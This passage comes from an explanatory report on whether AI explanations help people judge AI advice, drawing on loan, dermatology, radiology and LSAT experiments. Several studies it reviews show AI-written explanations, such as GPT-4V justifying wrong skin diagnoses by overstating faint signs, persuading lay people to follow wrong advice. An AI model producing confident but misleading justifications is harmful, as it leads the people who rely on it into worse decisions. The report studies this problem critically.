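A team that measured only accuracy would report a tiny improvement, but the two rates show that the officers now resist half as many of the system's mistakes. They follow the advice in 35 of the 40 disagreements instead of 30, but are worse at telling good advice from bad. Following it in 35 disagreements chosen at random would give an expected net gain of 17.5, so their own judgement added only 1.5. Without the explanation, their judgement added 3 to an expected 15. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between what people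 lose by following advice too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

An officer who always followed the system would get 80 decisions right, more than the officers got right in either column. One who switched and resisted whenever they should would get 90. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who do better with advice than either they or the system would alone. The officers do not meet that standard with or without the explanation.

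In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When LIME highlighted the words behind the system's advice, the share who switched to correct advice rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. The share who resisted wrong advice fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system's normal accuracy was 86 per cent, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right only half the time, to get enough cases of wrong advice. Overall accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to accuracy in normal use, which is another reason to report the two rates.

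Other experiments come closer to the invented case. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples switched to correct advice more often than people given feature attributions, but resisted wrong advice less often than people given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

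The two rates ignore cases in which person and system agree, so an explanation that alerts an officer to a mistake they share with the system improves neither rate. Deciding before seeing the advice may also make people more attached to their first answer than they would be at work. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers measure appropriate reliance in three main ways, and have done little to check whether these are valid across fields.

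People's reports of how much they rely on a system are a poor measure of how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, those reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation.

### Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

Accuracy and the two rates treat all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose the system's wrong advice mostly concerns large loans, so giving up a correct decision costs twice as much as correcting a mistake saves. The balance in the example is then 24 − 2 × 6 = 12 without the explanation and 27 − 2 × 8 = 11 with it, so the explanation makes the outcome worse.

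Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value explanations in this way, by how much they improve the expected result of a decision. The team lists the possible actions and states of the world, and gives each combination a payoff. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if the patient turns out to be healthy, and 0.5 if there is no biopsy. The doctor should therefore order one whenever disease is more likely than not. The team then estimates three values:

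- The most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information about each case. For the biopsy, this is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the same decision-maker could score by knowing only how common the disease is. If the value is close to zero, there is little for any explanation to improve.
- The part of this gain that people do not already achieve by themselves.
- The actual improvement in people's decisions when researchers give the explanation to some of them at random.

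Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from a case's data and the system's output is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A real loan officer may still benefit, because an explanatory chart can draw their attention to a missed payment they overlooked in the file.

They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the 10-point gain may therefore have had nothing to do with what the heat maps conveyed, which a comparison with no explanation would not have revealed. A fairer test also includes a group that receives an empty or random explanation, as the chess study did. In the other experiment, people judged whether product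 reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction. The second of the three values could have predicted this, because the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used.

Setting the payoffs is difficult because a lender and a refused applicant would set them differently. A successful complaint benefits the applicant and costs the lender money. The lender also does not know what each applicant will do with the letter. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests listing the decisions the listener might face and weighting each by its likelihood. If most refused applicants want to qualify next year and only a few want to contest the refusal, the weighted score will mostly reflect how well the letter serves the majority. A team that cares about the applicants who want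 to contest has to score the letter separately for them. An applicant who can do nothing about the refusal may still want to know the reason, but that wish does not affect the score unless someone includes it in the payoffs.

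## Do experts and lay people need different explanations?

How much an explanation improves someone's decisions may depend on what they already know. Medical images are a good way to test this, because a doctor and a patient can look at the same photograph of a mole, and a biopsy can show which of them is right. Few researchers have done so. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of how doctors examine skin under magnification, cites a survey of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

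### Two experiments on skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They ran their experiments online in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports the journal version's main results for lay people, which match the preprint's.

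In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). They had first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in the three diagnoses they thought most likely. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

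An AI classifier supplied a diagnosis for every photograph. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice:

- Bare prediction: the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it.
- Heat map: Grad-CAM marked the parts of the photograph that counted most.
- Similar pictures: three other photographs with the same diagnosis.
- Text: a few bullet points of reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

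The order of events also varied at random between participants. Some made their own diagnosis, then saw the advice and could change their mind. Others saw the advice immediately and reconsidered each case after the advice had disappeared.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the photograph. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculation, so its text could match how the classifier reached the diagnosis only by chance. The researchers also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, may have made the texts sound more confident.

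The other explanations were one-sided too. Someone whose mistaken diagnosis of melanoma came with similar pictures saw three photographs labelled as melanoma and none of the harmless moles that looked much the same.

### Lay people followed the text, right or wrong

Without AI, lay people classified 69.7 per cent of the photographs correctly, and with it 75.8 per cent. The table shows how each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

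| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but in the middle column a higher rank means more harm. As with the invented loan officers, the explanations raised both the gain and the loss, so they seem to have made people follow the classifier more often without making them better at judging it.

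The text persuaded people even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier's diagnosis was right but the dermatologists had rated the explanation low, the text raised lay people's accuracy by over 11 points more than the heat map did.

In one case the classifier mistook an atypical but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V justified this partly by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a sign the guide had taught participants to look for. But harmless moles can also be somewhat lopsided, and a lay person has not seen enough of them to know how much asymmetry is suspicious. According to Xu and colleagues, the texts rarely described features that were not there. More often they described a faint or partial sign as if it clearly met the criterion.

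AI advice helped lay people almost entirely by reducing false alarms. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

### The break-even point

The text did more damage than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong, yet it came out ahead overall because the AI was usually right. Each lay participant saw ten correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3 per cent:

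- text: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 points
- bare prediction: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.7 points

With a less accurate classifier, the losses would weigh more. If a is the share of diagnoses that are right, and if the effects stay the same, the text changes accuracy by 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) and the bare prediction by 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a). Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of the text:

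4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

This is positive when a is greater than 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58 per cent.

| Accuracy of the AI | Effect of the text | Effect of the bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| 60 per cent | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 75 per cent | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 83.3 per cent | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95 per cent | +11.7 | +7.4 |

Around the break-even point, lay people would make better decisions without the AI. The text improves on their unaided judgement only if the AI is at least about 61 per cent accurate, and the prediction alone does so only at about 63 per cent or above. On these figures, whenever an AI system is accurate enough to be worth consulting, lay people who read the text will make more correct decisions than those who see only the prediction.

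That conclusion treats all mistakes as equally serious. At an accuracy of 83.3 per cent, the text gains 4.0 correct answers per 100 decisions compared with the bare prediction and loses 1.1. Its advantage disappears if each lost answer does about 3.7 times as much harm as each gained answer does good. Such a ratio is quite possible for moles, because a false alarm usually leads only to a visit to the doctor, while false reassurance can delay the treatment of a cancer. Whether the text helps overall then depends on how many of the mistakes it adds are missed melanomas.

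The break-even point is also less exact than it looks. The text's extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18), its extra loss when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) and its overall advantage of 2.9 points (p = 0.10) were not statistically significant. The gap between how people did with right and with wrong advice was significantly wider with the text (p = 0.035), but with so many comparisons in one study, that is fairly weak evidence. The effects would probably not stay constant, since people who catch a tool making many mistakes are likely to follow it less.

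### Did physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians "were not tripped up" by incorrect assistance, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. The experiment is much weaker evidence that expertise protects clinicians from wrong advice than it seems.

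The physicians had to name a disease, which was harder than the lay people's task of choosing between two answers. Most of the cases came from four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21.1 points, as the lay people's did. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis was following bad advice, but this did not lower the measured accuracy.

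Physicians can show that they resist wrong advice only when their initial diagnosis is correct, and Schemmer and colleagues use these cases to measure self-reliance. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice. If physicians were as accurate on these as on the rest, their initial diagnosis was correct in about 44 of them across the experiment (153 × 2.5 × 0.115). Only about half of the physicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the advice, which leaves about 22 cases, or five or six for each kind of advice, too few to establish that any explanation was safe.

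The physicians were also cautious when the AI was right. With its help, their first answer was correct in about 33 per cent of cases, although the AI's diagnosis was correct in about 79 per cent. So they put a correct AI diagnosis first less than half the time. Some listed it lower down, since about 60 per cent of cases had a correct diagnosis somewhere among the three answers. Such caution protects people from an AI system's mistakes but also deprives them of much of its benefit. In this experiment, the physicians' main problem was following the AI too little, whereas the lay people mainly followed it too much.

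The physicians' caution might have served them better in real use. The researchers selected the cases so that the classifier's accuracy would be 79 per cent, but in their own tests its balanced accuracy on the four main conditions, which gives each condition equal weight, was only 48 per cent. For the lay people's task it was 85 per cent, close to the accuracy the participants saw.

### What the text did for physicians

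The prediction alone raised the accuracy of the physicians' first answers by 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 for the heat map, 21.0 for the similar pictures and 17.7 for the text. The order was reversed for lay people, who gained most from the text and least from the prediction alone. Zewe reports that doctors did best without an explanation, which might suggest that they should not get one.

The bare prediction did 8.1 points better than the text, but with fewer than 40 physicians for each kind of advice, the difference was not significant. The data are compatible with the text doing anywhere from 20.7 points worse than the bare prediction to 4.4 points better. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When the researchers counted all three answers, the heat map produced the largest gain (48.8 points), followed by the bare prediction (45.0) and the text (36.9). The text came last under both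 scoring methods, but the evidence that the bare prediction is better than the heat map is very weak.

The text may also have helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be wrong. Among those who read it, the more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians without AI. This could matter as much as a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who recognises the limits of their knowledge can refer the patient to a specialist. Among lay people, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

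Seeing the advice first did not significantly change final accuracy in either group, but Xu and colleagues found that people deferred to it more. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians who read the text. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' firewall. But the experiment had eight combinations of advice and order, with about 19 physicians in each, so the increase represents three or four people.

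### What the medical students add

The students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing them avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (plausible range 0.4 to 13.0). In both groups, people who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be deferential.

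This is the best evidence in the study that knowledge protects people from an AI system's mistakes, but the measure has a flaw. Someone who never looks at the advice still counts as deferential if their own answers are wrong in every case where the advice was wrong. A physician who is right 11.5 per cent of the time has a 0.885² = 0.78 chance of getting two such cases wrong, so nearly four in five physicians who ignored the AI could count as deferential. If students know less than physicians, more of them will count as deferential even if they trust the AI no more than physicians do.

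The same flaw affects another of the study's findings, that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people got 65.8 per cent right and the others 72.5 per cent. Orson Xu, the lead author, told MIT News that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the likeliest to be led astray. He may well be right, but weaker diagnosticians would fail the test more often even if everyone trusted the AI equally. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of self-reliance would avoid this problem.

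### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment with specialists points the other way from the physicians' results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a brief description and at least one scan. The radiologists had almost 14 years of experience on average. One group worked alone, and three groups had advice from the language model GPT-4 in different formats:

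| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer with little or no explanation | 75 per cent | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification | 65 per cent for the first, 80 for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 per cent | +12.2 points |

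The radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

However, the radiologists in the three groups received different diagnoses as well as different explanations. For one patient, whose melanoma of the eye had spread to many organs, the step-by-step version correctly traced the tumours to the eye, while the list put a different type of cancer first. Over the 20 cases, GPT-4 was right 16 times when it reasoned step by step and 15 times when it gave a short answer. Radiologists who copied the advice without reading any reasons would have been 5 points more accurate with the step-by-step version, which could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

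The radiologists must have corrected some of the list's wrong first choices, though, perhaps by picking a better diagnosis from further down. If they had simply copied, the group with the list would have finished 10 points behind the group with the short answer, but it finished only 2.5 points behind.

The advantage of the reasoning over the short answer also became less certain (p = 0.08) when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. It shrank to 2.5 points when they adjusted instead for decision time and the length of the advice and the answers. The second adjustment may be too strict, because reasoning takes more words and more time to read than a short answer.

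Xu and colleagues' design is better in this respect, because the classifier's diagnosis did not depend on the kind of explanation given. A strength of Spitzer and colleagues' study is that the participants were good at the task. An experiment that gave radiologists the same diagnosis with and without reasoning, and included enough wrong diagnoses, would combine the two strengths.

### An expert in what?

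The primary care physicians were experts in medicine, but at 11.5 per cent accuracy they were close to beginners at naming these skin diseases from a photograph. The radiologists, also called experts, were working in their own field. This difference in experience with the task may matter more than the difference between doctors and patients.

Doctors outside their speciality can benefit a great deal from an explanation. In one experiment, 222 doctors, some of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine, reviewed X-rays with correct advice. Some of the advice came with a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy to roughly that of the radiologists, and the non-radiologists rated the marked advice as better. The marks had no significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy, though they seemed to help in one particularly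 hard case. Most of the cases were easy for the radiologists, which left them little room to improve. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment did not test whether the marks would have misled the non-radiologists when the advice was wrong.

Less expert doctors also gain more from the AI's advice itself, and researchers need to separate this gain from the effect of an explanation. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the accuracy of physicians who were not skin experts from 43.8 to 53.9 per cent. Accuracy among trainees outside dermatology rose from 30.7 to 54.7 per cent. In another study from the review, adding explanations to the advice made clinicians more confident but no more accurate.

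Specialists can gain a little from explanations in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists judging images had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with an AI system's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists, stayed the same for 22 and fell for 20.

Orson Xu attributes the difference between the groups to how people use an explanation. A clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind checks the explanation against that diagnosis, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits most of the results. A non-radiologist who sees a mark on an X-ray knows enough anatomy to look at the spot and judge what is there. A radiologist can check each step of GPT-4's reasoning against the scan and the patient's history. A lay person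 can see that a mole is lopsided but can't tell whether it is lopsided enough to be a melanoma. None of the experiments measured how people used the explanations, so this remains an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

If this is right, a design team should ask what the reader can check, because job titles are only a rough guide to that. A dermatologist could use reasons that refer to visible features, and would notice if the reasons were weak. A primary care physician might need reference pictures of conditions they rarely see, including those easily confused with the suggested diagnosis.

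Lay people are the hardest group to choose an explanation for. Xu and colleagues suggest showing them similar pictures instead of text, because comparing pictures takes active effort. But in their experiment, when the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17.0 points with similar pictures and 14.6 points with only the AI's prediction. Pictures of both melanomas and harmless moles might work better, but the experiment did not include them.

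### What doctors and patients like and trust

Experts and lay people differ less in their preferences than in their performance. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study based on clinical scenarios. Both the physicians and the people standing in for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals. This may be because patients want to know what they could change, like the readers in Ahn and colleagues' experiment who preferred a counterfactual for a refused loan.

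Trained professionals also trust a system more when it explains itself. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated their trust in AI in 16 imaginary clinical situations. An explanation affected their trust about six times as much as the system's stated accuracy did (coefficients of 0.63 and 0.10). A familiar interface and agreement among colleagues mattered about as much as an explanation. The professionals only rated descriptions, so they may behave differently with a real patient. The effect of accuracy would probably have been larger if the stated figures had been further apart.

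Ríos-Díaz also found that demographic characteristics accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's initial trust in AI. A hospital that gives doctors one explanation and patients another will therefore still have very trusting and very sceptical people in both groups.

### What newer models change

Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the 2023 models that wrote the explanations for the radiologists and for the skin experiments. Skin classifiers have advanced too. Xu and colleagues used about 109,000 images, while Yan, Li and Ge (2026) trained DermFM-Zero, a dermatology model that works with both images and text, on more than 4 million items of data.

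The more accurate the AI, the more the break-even calculation favours the text. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the text would raise lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points, and the bare prediction would raise it by 7.4. The bare prediction would then be the better choice only if each correct answer lost to the text did more than 14 times as much harm as each one gained did good. At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, the threshold is 3.7 times.

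These figures still depend on people reacting to right and wrong advice as they did in 2024. Someone who has seen an AI system be right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer, and a system that writes better may be more persuasive when it is wrong. Each wrong diagnosis could then cause a loss of more than 21.1 points, even though wrong diagnoses would be rarer.

The remaining mistakes may also be of a different kind. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people tended to do better when a case had atypical symptoms or something unexpected in the picture. If newer models still fail mainly on unusual cases, people will need to rely on their own judgement in the cases they have the least experience with.

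The more accurate a model is, the more correct diagnoses physicians will pass over if they are cautious about its advice. Physicians in the skin experiment failed to rank first more than half of the correct diagnoses. If a system is almost always right, the most useful explanation for them might be one that persuades them to accept a correct diagnosis. That same persuasiveness makes an explanation dangerous for a lay person when the diagnosis is wrong.

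## Why do explanations mislead people who rely on them?

Even explanations that described the model correctly have misled people, including one that consisted of the model's entire formula. In those cases, the designers had misjudged what the audience would do with the explanation. A more faithful method might therefore not have prevented the harm done by GPT-4V's persuasive texts about moles, even though GPT-4V wrote them without access to the classifier's calculation.

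### Data scientists who took the chart's word for it

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested explanation tools on the people who use them most. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

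The exercise contained six kinds of problem that other data scientists had described in interviews. For example, the researchers had replaced the age of 10 per cent of the high earners with the average, 38, as software sometimes does when a value is missing. This produced a suspicious spike at 38 in the charts.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant wrote about the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must be showing them for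 a reason.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 more people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they had not completely ignored what the charts showed. But they were no more likely to express suspicion, and they rated the model as equally ready for use.

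The tools' designers expected data scientists to search the charts for faults, but many looked for a story that would make the charts seem sensible. The developer in the loan example found the empty income fields because complaints about low scores prompted a search. Everyone in the study used a tool, so the study does not show that the charts made anyone worse at finding problems. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay people trusted such tools too much.

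### A readable formula that made a mistake harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can read a model's calculation are better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two inputs or eight, but the two versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments.

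People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $1.05 million for bathrooms alone, which made the price unreasonably high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, which scaled prices down to a level familiar to most Americans, had the same result.

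Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Their price estimates were further from the model's, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, seeing the formula was again harmful.

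The researchers had designed this trap after seeing from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The display that helped them find this flaw hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor may still be much better off with an interpretable model, but a loan officer with a queue of applicants may need a warning about unusual cases more than the formula.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

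Early experiments often found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these experiments the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone recognised 51 per cent of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

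Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the LSAT questions.

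On the beer reviews, people were 82 per cent accurate alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted words as an explanation. The AI alone was 84 per cent accurate. The explanations added nothing overall because their effects cancelled out. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy did not improve significantly even when a researcher picked the phrases to highlight, though more participants found the AI's help useful.

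For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

Language models can write fluent reasons for any prediction, and these explanations can mislead people who rely on them. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions and, for most participants, an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

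The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the language became more persuasive, but found no measurable drop. Exploratory analyses suggested that the persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A developer therefore can't count on a neutral tone to prevent overreliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's prediction didn't improve it further. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. As with the beer reviews, such averages can hide a benefit and a harm of similar size.

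### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether this review protects patients. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays.

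Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays. Without AI, they were 73.0 per cent accurate, and the predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
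|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which would be well over half of the original loss. The experiment therefore shows that a hospital can't rely on heat maps to counter bias, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

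The heat maps contained a warning that many clinicians did not act on, but unlike the explanations in the other failures, they did not make clinicians follow the biased models more. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map marked bones outside the lungs, whose density reveals a patient's age. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed pneumonia.

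Clinicians know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but they may not have known that the colours mark whatever influenced the model rather than where it found disease. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The regulators' approach assumes that clinicians understand the explanation.

### When an explanation helped people catch mistakes

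Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of reasoning. Students of science and engineering either solved visual puzzles, in which they chose the missing picture in a pattern, or answered LSAT questions. The AI's answer was right in six cases out of ten. Each form of support went to 20 people:

| Task and support | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
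|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and language model's explanation | 84.2 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 57.0 per cent |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities for all options | 75.8 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5 per cent | 27.5 per cent | 48.5 per cent |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities for all options | 55.0 per cent | 35.0 per cent | 47.0 per cent |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 55.5 per cent |
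| LSAT: answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 72.5 per cent |

On the puzzles, people with an explanation corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers and people with probabilities corrected 30 of 80, but the revised version of the paper reports that error recovery did not differ significantly between the forms of support (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised neural network, so the two groups saw different mistakes, which makes them harder to compare. Without AI, people solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so many who distrusted a wrong answer would still have failed to find the right one.

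On the LSAT, explanations written by the language model ChatGPT-5 helped people follow more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. People were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. The higher accuracy has strong statistical support. The evidence on error correction is less certain, because the paper prints identical test results for accuracy and error correction, which may be a copying mistake. Even with these explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

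In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, expert explanations made people worse at LSAT questions that the AI got wrong. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, but found that the explanations seemed, if anything, to help. One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues compared the explanations with a display that included the AI's confidence, whereas Cohen and colleagues compared them with the AI's answer alone. The participants and the wrong answers they had to reject also differed.

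### Three theories of what goes wrong

One theory is that people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. A separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 27 people, fits this theory well. Seeing the AI's answer to a puzzle raised people's accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent but didn't change their confidence. When they were then shown an explanation, their confidence rose, but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8 per cent.

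Other cues can work in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI system that assessed both photographs and specifications. When the display showed that the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, though the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

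Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If studying an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, accepting the answer is easier. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but a heat map on an X-ray doesn't show a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

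The theories make different predictions:

| Result | Explanation as a sign of competence | Effort of checking | Means of verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow right and wrong advice more often | Predicts it | Predicts it only if people read the explanation instead of checking | Predicts that they can't tell the two apart, but not that they follow more |
| The apartment formula makes no difference on ordinary cases but does harm on an odd one | Wrongly predicts more agreement on both | Fits, if the formula made the odd layout harder to notice | Wrongly predicts a benefit, because the formula revealed the fault |
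| Heat maps don't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model | Wrongly predicts that they increase the harm | Fits, if interpreting the map took too much effort | Predicts it |
| Explanations help people correct wrong LSAT answers | Does not predict it | Predicts it, if the reasons were easier to check than the question | Predicts it |

The theory based on the need for verification best predicts when explanations help. A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also supports it. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence they saw to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The apartment experiments show the theory's limits, since people did not use the means of verification on the screen.

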